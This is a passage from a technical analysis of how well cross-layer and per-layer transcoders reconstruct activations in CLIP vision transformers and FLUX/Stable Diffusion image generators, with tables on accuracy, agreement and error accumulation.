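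Accuracy falls as the replacement starts earlier and covers more layers. The supplement to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* states that, for patches, accuracy improves as more layers are replaced. This must be a slip, since the supplement's tables and the main text show a decline. Accuracy rises from top to bottom in those tables, but each row replaces fewer layers than the one above.

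Accuracy also hides many changes. With the summary token replaced in all 12 layers, accuracy was 0.07 points higher than the original's in the supplement's test, yet 10.4% of the images received a different class. Top-class agreement, the counterpart of top-token agreement, shows the differences better:

| Layers replaced | Summary token only | Patches only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 89.6% | 64.8% |
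| 7 to 11 | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| 10 and 11 | 92.8% | 97.5% |

In the last two layers, errors on the summary token do more harm than errors on the patches, but over the whole model they do less. Errors on this token hardly accumulated across layers. Replacing its MLP in layer 11 alone reduced agreement to 94.6%, and replacing its MLPs in the other 11 layers as well reduced it by only another 5 points.

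Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the CLT's reconstruction of the summary token draws on many layers, so it is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Another likely reason is that the patches stay almost free of error when only the summary token is changed, so attention still gives it nearly correct information. The intervention is also much smaller, because ViT-B/32 has 49 patches at CLIP's usual resolution and the summary token is just one of 50 tokens.

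If averaging over patches cancels errors, ViT-B/16 should lose less than ViT-B/32, because it divides the same image into four times as many patches. When transcoders replaced all MLPs on all tokens, ViT-B/16 lost 3.4 points on ImageNet-100, another set of photographs, while ViT-B/32 lost 11.5. But ViT-B/16's transcoders also left less of the variance unexplained, 5.5% compared with 10%, so the difference can't be attributed to averaging.

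Small differences in reconstruction error can accompany large differences in accuracy. In the same ViT-B/16 test, a CLT with JumpReLU left 5% of the variance unexplained and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. A version that kept the 128 activations with the largest absolute value left 9% unexplained and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, about 11 times as much.

The experiments also test the claim that CLTs accumulate less error than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). With all MLPs replaced on all tokens of ViT-B/32, the PLTs did better on each of the three datasets:

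| Dataset | Original | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

This is the opposite of the result in the 18-layer language model. When the replacement started at layer 7, the CLTs were slightly ahead on all three datasets. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the results do not show a general advantage for CLTs.

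The agreement rates aren't comparable with the 50% from the 18-layer model, because CLIP's prediction here is one of 100 classes, while a language model's is one of tens of thousands of tokens. The 18-layer test also used selected tokens.

### An image generator that runs four times

The image generator FLUX.1 schnell starts from random noise and refines it in four denoising steps, running the same network each time. Each step after the first takes the previous step's output as its input. The network works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns into pixels after the last step.

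*DifFRACT* replaces 32 MLPs in every step, one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each of the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. The other 41 blocks keep their own MLPs, although the paper calls the result the full replacement model. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders.

On 512 prompts, the final latents of the replaced and original models had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 (median 0.796) and a mean squared difference of 0.479 (median 0.431). In the ten pairs of images shown, composition, object placement and style are preserved, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differ.

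The score of 0.784 is hard to judge because the paper includes no baseline, such as the score with the 32 MLPs removed. If both models start from the same noise and prompt, even a poor replacement might score well above zero.

The closest reference point is a test of the local replacement model, whose output should equal the original model's but has tiny rounding differences. The researchers used the replacement model in one denoising step at a time and ran the original model in the other three.

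| Step with the local model | Original steps afterwards | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.985 | 0.025 |
| Second | 2 | 0.998 | 0.0031 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

The squared difference is six to eight times larger for each additional step that follows, and about 300 times larger in the first row than in the last. Part of this increase may reflect differences between the steps themselves, but the pattern suggests that even the original network greatly amplifies a small error over repeated runs. The transcoders' errors are much larger than rounding errors and enter in all four steps, yet the final squared difference is only about 19 times that in the first row. Growth must therefore slow once the images differ substantially.

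When a language model generates text, each run passes only a token to the next, so a small error doesn't affect the next run's input unless it changes which token is chosen. If the model passes a continuous latent instead, any error in the latent carries over into the next run's input.

More steps don't necessarily mean more accumulated error. A later version of *DifFRACT* repeats the test on two other generators, again replacing 32 MLPs in each. FLUX.1 dev, which has the same layout as schnell but takes 50 steps, reached a mean cosine similarity of 0.838. Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, which takes 40 steps, reached 0.922, though its image transcoders had much lower reconstruction errors and many more active features.

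The size of the steps may help explain this. At each step, these generators predict a direction and move the latent part of the way along it. With 50 steps, each prediction affects a much smaller part of the path than with four. Suppose the steps are equal, every prediction has an error of length 1, and later steps don't amplify earlier errors. Errors that always point the same way then add up to 1 over the whole path, however many steps there are. Independent errors mostly cancel, as they do when averaging over tokens, and add up to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ steps, which is 0.5 for four steps and 0.14 for 50.

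Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps of FLUX.1 schnell removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never did. An error in the text stream can therefore change what the picture shows only if it comes early. The text transcoders were far more accurate than the image transcoders, which may be why the replaced model kept the right objects and lost mostly fine detail.
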